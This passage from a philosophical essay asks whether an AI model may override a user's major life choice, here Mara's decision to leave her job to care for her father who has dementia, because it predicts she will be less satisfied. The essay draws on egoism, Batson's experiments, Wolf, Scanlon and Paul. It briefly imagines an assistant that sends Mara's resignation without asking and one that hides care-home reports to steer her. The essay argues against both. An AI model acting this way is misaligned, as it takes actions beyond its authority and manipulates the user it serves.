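Someone who makes Mara break her promise to her father may wrong him, even though only she made the promise. In *Lumley v Gye* (1853), an English court held that a theatre manager could sue a rival who had induced a singer to break her exclusive contract with him. Family promises aren't contracts, but making someone break one without her consent seems at least as bad as talking her into it. Giving Mara an honest forecast is different, because she can still keep her word or ask her father to release her.

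His dementia makes release more difficult. If he said years ago that he never wanted her to give up her career for him, she could reasonably treat that as a release, and an assistant that knew about it should remind her. If he said nothing and can no longer understand the question, he may be unable to release her at all, and the assistant can't do it for him. It may have good evidence that he would be safer or calmer in a care home, and Mara should want to hear it, since she is going for his sake. But a forecast about him doesn't release her, even if he might have released her because of it when he still could.

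### Does she help because helping feels good?

All this assumes that people sometimes act for the sake of others, which psychological egoists deny. In *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, May (2011) describes their view as the claim that everything a person does intentionally is ultimately self-interested in some sense. The aim premise depends on a narrower claim, that the ultimate goal is always to feel good, because someone who cares only about power or fame is an egoist but doesn't aim at satisfaction.

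The economist James Andreoni gave the idea a mathematical form around 1990 to explain donations to charity. If donors cared only about how much a charity receives in total, then a one-dollar tax that the government passed on to the charity should make them give one dollar less. Studies usually find that donations fall by less than that. Andreoni suggested that people also get a "warm glow" from giving, and wrote a donor's utility as

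U = U(x, G, g),

where x is what she consumes herself, G is the total that everyone gives, and g is her own gift. A pure altruist cares about G but not separately about g. For Mara, we can let G be all the care that her father receives and g the part that she gives. Moving him to an equally good home would leave G unchanged but reduce g, so a Mara who wanted the glow would object.

Mara would also object if she had promised to look after him. The formula shows that it matters to her who does the caring, but not why. It might feel good to do it herself, or she might have given her word. Similarly, donors might give more than a pure altruist would because they consider it their fair share. Andreoni's model is therefore compatible with the aim premise, but doesn't support it without separate evidence that g matters to people only because of how giving feels.

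Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, had already answered the claim about feelings in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that we get pleasure from many things only because we already want them. A father enjoys hearing that his daughter has recovered because he wanted her to recover, and the news would not have pleased him if he had been indifferent. The warm glow of helping likewise seems to presuppose some concern for the person helped or for doing right.

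Butler's argument has limits. Some pleasures, such as that of a pleasant smell, need no prior desire. And once people know that helping makes them feel good, they can help to get that feeling, much as Mara in version B goes to avoid guilt. Butler also doesn't show that the prior desire is for the other person's good in itself. A man might want his neighbour to recover because the neighbour owes him money. Butler shows that feeling good about helping doesn't prove a selfish motive, but he doesn't show what the motive is in any given case.

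### Batson's escape experiments

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent decades studying why empathic concern leads people to help. Empathic concern means feeling for someone in need, rather than feeling what she feels. In-Mind's *Altruism* lists three egoistic explanations: people may help to end their own distress at the sight of suffering, to escape punishment, or to gain a reward. Punishment can include guilt, and rewards can include the warm glow of helping.

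The best-known experiments test whether people help others to relieve their own distress. In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues had 44 female students watch a young woman, Elaine, who pretended to receive electric shocks. Each student then had a chance to take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. If they declined, half of the students could leave after watching two of the ten rounds, while the other half would have to watch all ten.

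To vary empathy, the researchers showed each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers that were either similar to the student's own or different. In an example quoted in the online discussion *not for the sake of selfishness alone*, if a student's favourite magazine was *Cosmopolitan*, Elaine's was *Seventeen* in the similar version and *Newsweek* in the dissimilar one. The table shows how many students offered to take the shocks.

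| How Elaine seemed | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Someone who wants only to end her own distress should leave if she can, since leaving is easier than taking electric shocks. The students with low empathy mostly did this, while nearly all of those with high empathy offered to help even when they could leave. The high-empathy students may have felt sympathy in Sen's terms, but they don't seem to have acted on it for their own benefit, because they passed up an easier way to feel better. On Peacock's reading, help that doesn't depend on a benefit to the helper counts as commitment.

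Each group had only eleven students, so the two high-empathy figures represent ten students and nine. With groups this small, the experiment can't rule out that easy escape makes some difference to empathic people. A deeper criticism is that leaving the room may not end the distress. Someone who feels for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her, or to feel guilty, and may take the shocks to avoid that. The experiment let students stop watching, but Mara in version B wants to escape guilt, which she would still feel at the office.

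Batson and others ran further experiments to address these gaps. In some, they gave people a good excuse for not helping, such as being told that most others had refused, and people with high empathy still tended to help. In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues told some participants that a training session would soon erase their memory of the person in need. Among participants with high empathy, those told this helped about as readily as those who expected to remember. These results make the distress and guilt explanations less plausible, although each experiment tests only one version of them.

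Robert Cialdini and colleagues objected in 1997 that people who feel empathy may see part of themselves in the other person, so that helping that person would be a way of helping themselves. They found that empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once they accounted for this sense of oneness. But their participants mostly said what they would do in imagined situations. People can also feel close to someone without mistaking that person's interests for their own, as Mara could with her father, who has dementia.

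In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), Batson suggests that empathic concern grew out of parental care. If so, its strength should depend on how much someone resembles a child who needs care, rather than how much they resemble us. He and his colleagues tested this in 2005 by asking undergraduate women about their feelings for a patient recovering from an injury. The women felt more concern when the patient was a child, a dog or a puppy than when the patient was another student, who was presumably more like them.

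The evidence is stronger for people moved by tenderness than for people who act from duty. In experiments published in 1997, Batson and colleagues let participants decide whether they or a stranger would get the more attractive of two tasks. Many chose to flip a coin, which most people considered fair, but about nine in ten of those who flipped it still gave themselves the better task. Many people apparently want to look fair without giving anything up. Some who say they owe a parent their care may be similar, although someone who gives up a good job has done more than say so.

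### Does she simply prefer to go?

Sen claimed that commitment involves choosing against one's preferences, and some of his readers disagree even though they accept that people can have unselfish motives. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) introduces a set of papers on the question. Daniel Hausman thinks that a preference is a ranking of options that takes into account everything the person cares about, including her duties. If Mara considers her job, her comfort and her father and then decides to go, going is what she prefers, all things considered. Philip Pettit accepts that commitment can change a person's goals, but he finds it hard to understand how she could act intentionally on a goal that isn't hers at all.

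Sen replied with the case of an airline passenger who is enjoying the sunshine at her window. The man beside her asks her to pull down the shade so that he can see the silly game he is playing on his computer. She does it, though she doesn't share his goal and thinks he would be better off reading a newspaper. Sen takes this to show that people can make room for others' goals without adopting them. Pettit could answer that the passenger is pursuing her own goal of being considerate.

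Pettit's answer seems right as far as it goes, but much of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "preference". In *Rational Fools*, Sen complained that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. He says commitment destroys the assumption that the chosen option must be at least as good as the others *for the person choosing it*. Hausman's all-things-considered ranking doesn't depend on that assumption. On Peacock's interpretation, committed choices go against preference because they rest on a reason that holds whatever the person expects for her own welfare. Hausman would count that reason among the things that determine what she prefers.

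Even if Hausman and Pettit are right that every voluntary choice expresses a preference, the aim premise in the argument for override follows only if every preference is ultimately about feelings. Mara prefers to be the one who looks after her father. Anyone who calls this a preference for her own satisfaction is again assuming psychological egoism, and has to defend it against Butler and Batson. If the defender of override instead defines what is best for Mara as whatever she most prefers, Overvold's problem about self-sacrifice returns, and the assistant has even less reason to stop her.

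Treating commitment as a preference makes it easier for the assistant to include the forecast of 5 in Mara's ranking as something she cares about, alongside her duty to her father. But how much the lost point counts, and whether it may count at all, depends on her values and on what she promised him.

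## Meaning and identity

Suppose Mara's father, while he still could, released her from any promise, and a nearby care home would look after him as well as she can. She might still go to him. She would have no promise to keep and wouldn't improve his care, but to her, being with him now is part of loving him. Her choice would express a value instead of producing a result. People go to funerals for similar reasons. Attending doesn't benefit the dead friend and may make the mourners miserable, but staying away would treat the friendship as if it had mattered little.

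### Choices that express a value

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson built a theory of rational action on this idea in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She thinks we value people and things in different ways, such as loving, respecting or admiring them, and that an action is rational if it adequately expresses an attitude that the person or thing merits. Results still matter, because caring about someone includes caring what happens to them. If Mara insisted on nursing her father herself and did it badly while a good nursing home had a free bed, she would be expressing her love poorly. Shared norms also help determine what attitude an act expresses. In some families a daughter shows love by moving in with her father, and in others by finding him a good home and visiting every Sunday.

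Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, doubts that Anderson needs such a general theory. Anderson has already argued that there are many kinds of value, and Piper finds it unclear why Anderson should then ground them all in one standard of rationality. The reply to the argument for override requires only that some choices are expressive, so it doesn't depend on whether Piper is right.

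Nozick also published a book on the subject in 1993, *The Nature of Rationality*, in which he treated expression as one more quantity to add up. An act can stand for something, and he thought that some of the value of what it stands for carries over to the act, even if the act does nothing to bring that thing about. He called this symbolic utility. For example, someone may support a drug law that doesn't reduce drug use because the law stands for society's opposition to drugs. Nozick proposed that a rational person chooses the act A with the highest decision value:

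DV(A) = W<sub>c</sub> × CEU(A) + W<sub>e</sub> × EEU(A) + W<sub>s</sub> × SU(A).

CEU is causal expected utility, which weights each outcome by how likely the act is to cause it. EEU is evidential expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability given that the person chooses the act, so it includes things the act reveals but doesn't cause. SU is symbolic utility, and the three Ws are the weights the person gives to each kind of utility.

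Suppose satisfaction is the only outcome and depends partly on whether Mara is already resilient. Going brings 6 if she is and 4 if she isn't, while staying brings 8 if she is and 6 if she isn't. If she is equally likely to be resilient or not, the causal figures are 5 for going and 7 for staying. But suppose four in five people who go are resilient, compared with one in five who stay. Going is then evidence that she is resilient, and its evidential figure is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6. The figure for staying is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.4.

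| | Weight | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal expected utility | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Evidential expected utility | 0.2 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Symbolic utility | 0.3 | 9 | 2 |
| Decision value | | 6.32 | 5.38 |

Going wins only because of what it stands for. With Mara's own forecast of 6, going would have scored 7.02. The assistant's correction lowers the score by 0.7 but doesn't change the result.

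The weights and symbolic utilities here are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure them. We have no basis for scoring standing by one's father at 9 and a satisfying year at 7, and an adviser could get either answer by adjusting the weights. The formula does show how a forecast can be accurate and relevant without settling the choice. Anderson would object to adding these values at all, because someone who loves her father doesn't treat that love as a quantity to balance against her comfort.

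### Meaning and the feeling of fulfilment

Many people would say that Mara's choice is about living meaningfully. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), the philosopher Susan Wolf starts from things she does out of love, such as visiting her brother in a drab hospital room and staying up all night to sew butterfly wings for her daughter's Halloween costume. She doesn't think that either is best for her or required by duty. A gardener or a cellist may likewise put in more hours than are good for her, for the sake of the garden or the music.

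Wolf argues that meaning arises when people love things worthy of love and engage with them in a positive way. All the parts are necessary. Someone who loves smoking pot all day has the love but not the worthy object, while an alienated worker may do something valuable without caring about it. The object needn't be grand. Wolf rejects a literal reading of the popular advice to serve something "larger than oneself" because it would exclude a life spent caring for one other person, such as a frail, ageing parent.

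Wolf uses "fulfilment" for the good feelings people have when they do what they love, which she distinguishes from pleasures such as riding a roller coaster. Fulfilling activities, including caring for a sick friend, can also bring considerable pain and stress. An assistant might therefore improve its forecast by predicting fulfilment as well as cheerfulness. But fulfilment is still a feeling, and Wolf considers it a form of hedonism to hold that only fulfilment matters.

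Wolf tests that view on Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. In a variation by the philosopher Richard Taylor, the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a drug in his veins that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor thinks Sisyphus now has a good life. Wolf thinks his life still lacks something, which can't be a feeling, since he feels as fulfilled as anyone could. She even suspects that the drug has harmed him, either by deluding him about the stone or by dulling his mind until he can't see how pointless the task is. She also doubts that his life would gain meaning if the stone happened to scare vultures away from a nearby town but he didn't care.

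On this account, a prediction that Mara will come to feel nothing for her father or the work bears on whether her years of caring would be meaningful, but a prediction that she will be tired and less satisfied does not. A prediction that she will do the work badly also bears on it. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* quotes a definition from Wolf's later work that requires a person to be "at least somewhat successfully engaged" in a valuable project.

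Mara need not be aiming at meaning. If she went in order to have a meaningful life, she would be treating her father partly as an opportunity. By contrast, in one of Wolf's own examples, Wolf wants the wings to stand out at a good angle, and whatever meaning the night has comes from caring about that.

### Projects, necessities and identities

Other philosophers start from who the person is. In the 1970s Bernard Williams argued that people have ground projects, which give them a reason to go on living. Most of our desires presuppose that we will be alive. I want dinner tonight because I expect to be hungry tonight. A ground project is part of why someone wants to go on living, so it makes little sense to ask her to drop it for a more satisfying future that she might then have no interest in. Williams thought it could be unreasonable to demand that anyone give up such a project even for the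 greater good of others. Mara may have a ground project centred on her father, but she may also have one centred on her job, in which case her choice is much harder than the fall from 7 to 5 suggests.

Harry Frankfurt added an account of what people mean when they say "I can't do otherwise". His best-known example is Martin Luther, who supposedly told his judges that he could do no other. Luther was able to utter a retraction, but he couldn't bring himself to will it, and he didn't want to be able to. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity. He also describes a mother who concludes that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but then finds that she can't go through with it and so discovers something about what she loves that she had missed while deliberating.

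An addict can't do otherwise either, but he may hate the craving and want to be rid of it. Frankfurt's distinction therefore depends on whether a person endorses the motive, and it separates the two versions of Mara well. In version B, guilt may make leaving feel impossible, but she would be glad to lose the guilt. In version A, she may find leaving her father equally impossible, and she wouldn't want a treatment that made it easy.

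Christine Korsgaard explains why such constraints have authority. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that a person who notices a desire still has to decide whether it is a reason to act, and that the person decides based on her practical identity, a description under which she values herself. Mara is a daughter, a colleague and perhaps a friend, and each description requires some things of her and forbids others. If she did what her identity as a daughter forbids, she would lose something that makes her life worth living in her own eyes. Korsgaard thinks people can reflect on a role and reject it, whereas Frankfurt thinks we have little immediate control over what we love.

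They disagree most about whether the value has to be a good one. Wolf says it does, at least for meaning, and one of her examples of a life that falls short is a woman whose world revolves around her goldfish. She notes that Frankfurt forcefully rejects this condition. In his view, people don't need to find something worthy before they love it, because loving it is what makes it important to them. Williams's ground projects needn't be moral either, and he discusses a version of the painter Gauguin who leaves his family to paint.

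Korsgaard's position is in between. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso has a practical identity too, and that it may require him to kill. Korsgaard answered that the Mafioso does have a kind of obligation, but also a deeper one to give up the role, because valuing himself under any description commits him to valuing humanity. Anderson requires that people could justify the attitude to each other. According to a 1995 review of *Value in Ethics and Economics* in the journal *Hypatia*, this test won't rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies.

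Choices based on bad values refute the aim premise as well as choices based on good ones, so the dispute between Frankfurt and Wolf matters more for what an adviser may do. Wolf imagines a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand. On Frankfurt's view it is hard to say that he has made a mistake, but Wolf's view allows a friend to tell him that he is wasting his life. In another of Wolf's examples, a wonderful woman gives up her career, home and friendships for a man who doesn't deserve her, and Wolf's view allows a friend to object to that too.

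### Why climbers go back

Mountaineers seem to choose misery knowingly. *Because It Is There* (1999), by the economist George Loewenstein, treats them as a problem for utility theory. According to a summary by Greenbook, a market-research site, he argues that the "unrelenting misery" of cold, exhaustion, altitude sickness and a high death rate fits neither the pursuit of sensory pleasure nor the pursuit of wealth. Climbers explain their motives poorly when asked directly (the title is George Mallory's uninformative answer about Everest), so Loewenstein turned to what they had written. The motives he discusses include mastery, meaning, the drive to finish what one has started, and the wish to prove something to oneself and to others.

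Philosophy Now's *What's the Value of Mountaineering?* points out that expeditions often fail, and that climbers go back even when they have no success to remember. This counts against the hedonist explanation that they climb for "type 2 fun", their term for something that is fun only in retrospect.

The fact that climbers return after a bad trip isn't quite decisive, because they may expect success next time or have forgotten how bad the last trip was. Loewenstein has argued in other work that people who are warm and fed underestimate how strongly cold and hunger will affect them. If that is why climbers return, they are making a forecasting error, and the aim premise could still be true of them. The best counterexample would be a climber who remembers the misery accurately, expects more of it with no compensating pleasure afterwards, and goes anyway.

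Walton College's *Why Do Consumers Risk Their Lives to Climb Mountains?* (2025) summarises a study based on interviews and fieldwork, which found that climbers get their satisfaction less from the summit than from months of preparation, skilful handling of danger and a changed sense of who they are. This supports the idea that identity matters to them. But the study also found that they are satisfied, so a forecast of satisfaction that included the training and the pride might favour climbing after all.

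### Where meaning and happiness come apart

If meaningful lives were always the happiest ones, advice based on predicted satisfaction would also lead people to meaningful lives. In *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013) questioned 397 American adults in three online surveys over a month. Participants rated their happiness on three items, such as "In general I consider myself happy", and their sense of meaning on three parallel items, all on seven-point scales. They decided for themselves what the words meant.

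Happiness and meaning tended to go together, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.70. To find differences between them, the researchers correlated happiness with other parts of life while holding meaning constant, and did the reverse for meaning. The second column of the table therefore compares people who find their lives equally meaningful, and the third compares people who are equally happy.

| | Link with happiness | Link with meaning |
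|---|---|---|
| Feels good much of the time | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Good health | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Stress | −0.47 | 0.18 |
| "I am a giver" | −0.17 | 0.32 |
| Tries to help people in need | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Time looking after children (parents only) | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| Watching television "reflects me" | −0.10 | 0.15 |

Mara's years of caring would probably involve stress and a lot of giving, both of which are associated in these figures with a meaningful but less happy life. A satisfaction score would reflect her lower happiness but leave out much of the meaning she gained.

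The negative links between giving and happiness appear only after the adjustment. Before it, people who tried to help others in need were slightly happier than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.11). Baumeister and colleagues suggest that helping makes life more meaningful, which makes people happier. If so, someone who helps gets both meaning and happiness, and few people will face the comparison that the −0.06 figure describes. The paper describes the link between being a giver and happiness as non-significant in its text but marks it (−0.17) as significant in its table.

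The study was exploratory. The researchers tested a large number of correlations, left out a few that "made little or no sense", and called their results tentative. The television result is a reason for caution. Of the 37 activities, 25, including snoozing and commuting, were linked to meaning when people said the activity reflected them, and none was linked to a lack of meaning. Perhaps expressing oneself makes life meaningful, as the researchers think, but people who tend to agree with survey questions would produce the same pattern. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, adds that the findings are specific to North America.

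Baumeister and colleagues conclude that people will pursue meaning even at the expense of happiness, but they didn't measure anyone's choices. Parents who spend more time with their children, for example, may find life more meaningful without having sought meaning. The survey of Cornell students provides better evidence about choice. The students' sense of purpose helped to predict what they would choose, even when their predicted happiness was held constant.

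### Does she go to feel good about herself?

The most serious objection to all this is that people act on their values in order to feel good about who they are. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec developed a model of such self-signalling. They assume that we don't fully know our own characters and learn about them partly from what we do. An act then has two kinds of utility:

total utility = outcome utility + λ × diagnostic utility.

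Outcome utility comes from the act's consequences. Diagnostic utility is the pleasure or pain a person gets from what the act reveals about her, and λ is how much she cares about what it reveals. *A Response to Prelec* discusses a Calvinist considering one pleasant sin and a former smoker considering one cigarette. In both cases the act itself would bring a net benefit, but it would reveal something bad about the person.

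If Mara is like this, she leaves her job because she takes going as evidence that she is a good daughter. The model predicts the same choice as Nozick's symbolic utility, and it also explains the choices of many of the climbers. But it could bring back the aim premise, with self-regard as the feeling people seek.

Part of the answer is that Mara expects to be happier if she stays, and that forecast should already include any pride in being a good daughter. If she goes for the pride, she is accepting a life she expects to be less happy for the gratification of learning that she is a good daughter. Her motive would then concern her feelings, but she wouldn't be aiming to feel as good as possible. The objector has to say that her ratings leave out this pride or that she misreported them.

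To separate the motives, suppose a pill would give Mara exactly the self-regard that going to care for her father would give her. She would stay in her job, forget taking the pill, and believe for the rest of her life that she had cared for him. If self-regard is all she wants, she should take the pill, since she would give up nothing for it. In version A she would refuse it, as she would the experience machine, because her father would still be without her. The former smoker would presumably refuse a similar pill. She wants to have stopped smoking, and a pill that convinced her she had stopped while she still smoked a packet a day would defeat her purpose. Most people welcome good news about themselves because they care whether it is true.

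Mara may still refuse the pill to protect her view of herself. If she accepted it, she would know, until she forgot, that she was willing to abandon her father for a comfortable illusion, and she may refuse to avoid learning that. A faster pill or more complete forgetting wouldn't remove this motive, because she has to decide before she takes the pill, and she can learn something about herself from any decision. Her refusal therefore shows that she wants more than to think well of herself later, but it doesn't rule out that she wants to think well of herself when she chooses.

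Self-signalling can motivate people only when they would learn something new about themselves, and this prediction could count against the model. A mother who has no doubt that she loves her daughter learns nothing about herself by sewing butterfly wings until dawn, so diagnostic utility gives her no reason to do it. If people who are sure of their own devotion do as much for their families as people who doubt it, something other than learning about themselves must be motivating them. A defender of the model could say that even the confident ones have hidden doubts, but would need evidence of those doubts besides the sewing.

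We don't know how many people would refuse such a pill. Nearly half of Hindriks and Douven's participants turned down a pill that gave pleasant experiences, but that pill didn't offer self-regard in place of a particular deed, and participants gave up nothing by refusing it in a questionnaire. Some people who say they are acting from love or principle would probably take the pill, and if Mara is one of them, she is closer to version B than she thinks.

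## Deciding for oneself

Suppose Mara hasn't made up her mind, and her assistant correctly predicts that she will decide to go to her father. It sends in her resignation and tells her afterwards. She will care for her father, and her life will go just as it would have if she had sent it in herself. She would still have a complaint, but it couldn't be about the result.

Her complaint is about self-authorship, which means shaping one's life by one's own decisions and has value apart from how well those decisions turn out. Mara's promise and her love for her father are reasons to go, while self-authorship is a reason for Mara, rather than anyone else, to decide whether she goes. It would apply equally if she were about to stay, and a better forecast of how she will feel in either life doesn't weaken it.

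### Mill and Raz on running one's own life

John Stuart Mill defended self-authorship in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), and some of his arguments hold up better than others against a good forecaster. In one, he says that a man can't get a coat to fit him unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that it is harder to fit him with a life than with a coat. This argument works well against custom, which offers everyone the same life, but poorly against an assistant that knows Mara well enough to predict what would suit her.

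Mill also valued the abilities people use when they choose. Someone who picks his own plan of life has to observe, foresee, judge and then hold to his decision, and Mill thought these powers, like muscles, grow only with use. He granted that others might guide a man along a good path even if he used none of these powers, but asked what such a man would be worth as a human being. An assistant that always chose well for Mara could leave her unable to choose well without it. That gives her a reason to make plenty of decisions herself, but not necessarily this one, since she could practise on others.

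Mill comes closest to the idea of self-authorship when he writes in *On Liberty* that a sensible person's own way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", whatever its other merits. In the chapter's title, he describes individuality as one of the elements of wellbeing, so he counts running one's own life as part of one's good. A strict hedonist can value choosing only because it is pleasant or leads to pleasure, and a good forecast of satisfaction would already include that pleasure.

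In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Such a person needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit with enough food, who can decide only things like when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. An assistant that settled Mara's job, home and friendships and left her to choose her dinner would leave her in a similar position, however satisfied she felt. If it hid good reports about her father's care home to get her to leave her job, she would make the decision herself, but the assistant would have manipulated her into it.

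Raz thinks that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things, and that choosing something doesn't make it good. Looking after a father is clearly worthwhile, but on Raz's view an adviser could still say that some autonomous choices deserve little respect.

### What a perfect forecast leaves

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *The Significance of Choice* (1986), distinguished several reasons for wanting to choose. When he orders from a menu, he wants food that he will like, and his own choice usually predicts that fairly well. He calls this the instrumental value of choice. It depends on how much he knows and on who else could choose. In an exotic restaurant, for example, he might eat better if a more sophisticated friend ordered for him.

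Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself. If he only wanted her to have something she liked, he would do better to let her pick it. But a present he chooses has demonstrative value, because it reflects his feelings about her, his memory of what she likes and his willingness to spend time on it. He also wants to furnish his own apartment and write his own lectures, although a decorator or a talented graduate student might do it better. He feels even more strongly about choosing his own career and how to live.

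Choice can have symbolic value too. Where adults normally decide something for themselves, taking the decision away from one adult implies that she is less competent than the others. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even if he eats worse, to avoid showing his ignorance of food and wine.

Now suppose the assistant can forecast perfectly. In the restaurant, Scanlon no longer has an instrumental reason to read the menu. He still has his reason to choose his wife's present himself, because she already knew what she would like and he had a reason not to ask her. If the assistant instead predicted which present he would have picked after an afternoon in the shops, his wife would get the same scarf, but he wouldn't have spent the afternoon thinking about her. If the assistant decided about Mara's job while her colleagues decided about their own, she could reasonably feel insulted even if it decided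 well.

Perfect foresight removes the instrumental value of choosing only if it covers everything Mara wants from the choice. Scanlon notes that people use choices to bring about much more than their own enjoyment. Mara could have a flawless forecast of her own satisfaction and still not know whether her father would be less frightened with her there. Symbolic value could also be lost, because it depends on a shared expectation that people make such decisions themselves. If everyone let an assistant choose their job, nobody would think less of Mara for doing so.

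People sometimes have reasons not to choose. Scanlon would rather not decide whether his friend or a stranger gets a job, since he doesn't want the result to reflect how he weighs merit against loyalty. For a similar reason, a woman in Mara's position might want her brother or a doctor to decide about the care home. Respecting her self-authorship would include letting her delegate that decision.

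Scanlon uses these distinctions to explain when laws that restrict people for their own good are likely to seem justified. The choice must risk a very serious loss in circumstances where people's own judgement protects them poorly. People must lose little demonstrative value by giving up the choice, and the tendency to choose wrongly must be widespread, so that the law doesn't treat any group as inferior. He thinks seat-belt laws cause only a trivial loss of freedom. The impact bias meets the condition about widespread error, but overriding Mara fails at least the condition about demonstrative value, because few decisions could show more about what her father means to her.

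### What people pay to keep control

It is hard to measure how much people care about deciding for themselves, because someone who insists on choosing may just expect to choose better. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate the two motives. Participants played for money in pairs. One player, the principal, could keep the right to decide or give it to the other, the agent. Whoever held the right chose between two projects, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent, and set an effort level, which determined the project's chance of success.

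The principal named the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over the decision right. At that level, keeping the right and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her. Each option amounted to a lottery with known chances and known payments to both players. Later in the experiment, the researchers offered her the same two lotteries with no decision right attached and found the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each.

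A principal who cared only about the results should value the two lotteries equally. On average, principals valued the lottery they required before giving up control 16.7 per cent more than the one they got by keeping it. So a principal who valued the lottery she got by keeping control at 100 points typically wanted one worth about 117 before she would let the agent decide. Concern for the agent's earnings can't explain the gap, because the lotteries included those earnings. A large majority of participants placed a positive value on control.

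The premium doesn't refute the aim premise, because the principals may have been paying for the good feeling of holding the right. The agent was also a stranger with his own interests, and people may resist a rival's control more than they would resist help from an assistant that works only for them. The participants were choosing between projects that meant nothing to them outside the laboratory. Decisions about careers and parents have far more demonstrative value, which might raise the premium, but they are also painful, and some people would pay to avoid them.

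A large enough gain can also outweigh an average premium of 17 per cent. Anyone who uses this result to argue against override therefore has to accept that it shows control to be one good that can be traded against others. It does not support the stronger view that Mara's decision is hers however large the gains from taking it away.

### Choices that change the chooser

So far, Mara has wanted the same things when deciding as when living with the result. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices for which this isn't true. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, such as what durian tastes like. Some also change what people care about. Paul thinks that having a child can do both. She also imagines an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that no human can understand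 it, but they are judging by values they acquired as vampires.

The usual way to make a rational choice is to give each outcome a probability and a value. Paul argues that in these cases a person can't supply the value, because she doesn't know what the new life would be like for her. Mara can't get it from a forecast that she will rate her life at 5, because she still wouldn't know what those days with her father will be like for her, or what she will care about when she gives that rating. Paul suggests that people can instead choose whether to discover the new life and the person they would become. Elizabeth Harman replies that testimony can be enough. If many people like Mara say that caring for a parent was good, she can reasonably believe them without knowing what it is like.

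Even if Harman is right, someone still has to decide whose satisfaction to count. Suppose after four years Mara would rate her life at 8 because she no longer cared about the work she gave up. She loves that work now and might see the change as a loss. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should combine the values of her past, present and future selves, giving each a weight.

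Suppose, using invented figures and ignoring her past, that Mara now values a life of caring at 8 and a life in her job at 3. If she went, her later self would value the life of caring at 4, and if she stayed, her later self would value staying at 7. With a weight of *w* on her present values, going scores 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) and staying scores 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*), so going scores higher if *w* is more than 3/8. A very good assistant might predict the 4 and the 7, but no forecast can supply *w*, because how much weight to give values she doesn't have yet is part of what she is deciding.

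Agnes Callard thinks this picture makes the change too abrupt. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work gradually toward new values. A student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She finds it dull for now and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She is there for the value of the music, not for the chocolate or a good grade, but she knows she can't yet fully appreciate that value. Callard calls this kind of reason "proleptic", meaning that a person acts on it in anticipation of a value she has only partly grasped.

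An assistant that withdrew the student from the class after three boring weeks would have predicted her boredom correctly but misunderstood why she was there. Mara may be an aspirant too, if she hopes to become more patient with her father than she has ever been. In that case, a prediction that she will hate the first year should count for less than a prediction that she will never learn patience. Her hopes also give special authority to the person she would become, and an eager adviser could misuse that authority. A drug that made the student love Mahler overnight would give her the taste she wanted, but she would have played no part in acquiring it.

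### When a change of values is predictable

One argument for paternalism relies on changes in a person's values and doesn't assume that she chose by mistake. The philosopher Paul Bou-Habib describes a person who cares so much about her youth that she will sacrifice a great deal in old age for small gains now. She saves nothing and neglects her health. At seventy, she no longer holds the values behind those choices, and she thinks she was wrong about what mattered, not merely unlucky.

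People usually deserve deference about their own lives because they know their own values best. But this young woman has no inside knowledge of what she will value at seventy, and someone who has watched many people grow old may predict it better. Leaving her alone also doesn't give her control over her whole life, since she will have spent in her youth the money she needs to live by her later values. Making her save needn't be disrespectful. It doesn't treat her as stupid or irrational, because the conflict is between two of her own judgements. Other people could wait and rescue her in old age instead, but that would often cost them much more.

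I find this persuasive for compulsory pensions.

The argument fits Mara less well. Old age comes to the young woman whatever she does, whereas Mara's later values depend partly on what she chooses now. After four years, she might be glad of her choice whether she had cared for her father or stayed in her job. To use the argument against going, an assistant would have to predict that she would come to reject that choice and wouldn't equally come to reject having stayed at work while her father declined. Keeping her at work would also be worse for her father, which an argument about protecting Mara from herself doesn't justify. If the risk is real, the assistant could suggest a year's unpaid leave, which would protect her later self without overriding anyone.

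### Predicting a patient's choice

An assistant could also try to predict what Mara would choose rather than how she would feel. That would at least take account of her commitments, since a good model of version A would predict that she goes because she owes it to her father. Medical ethicists are debating a similar proposal for patients who can't speak for themselves.

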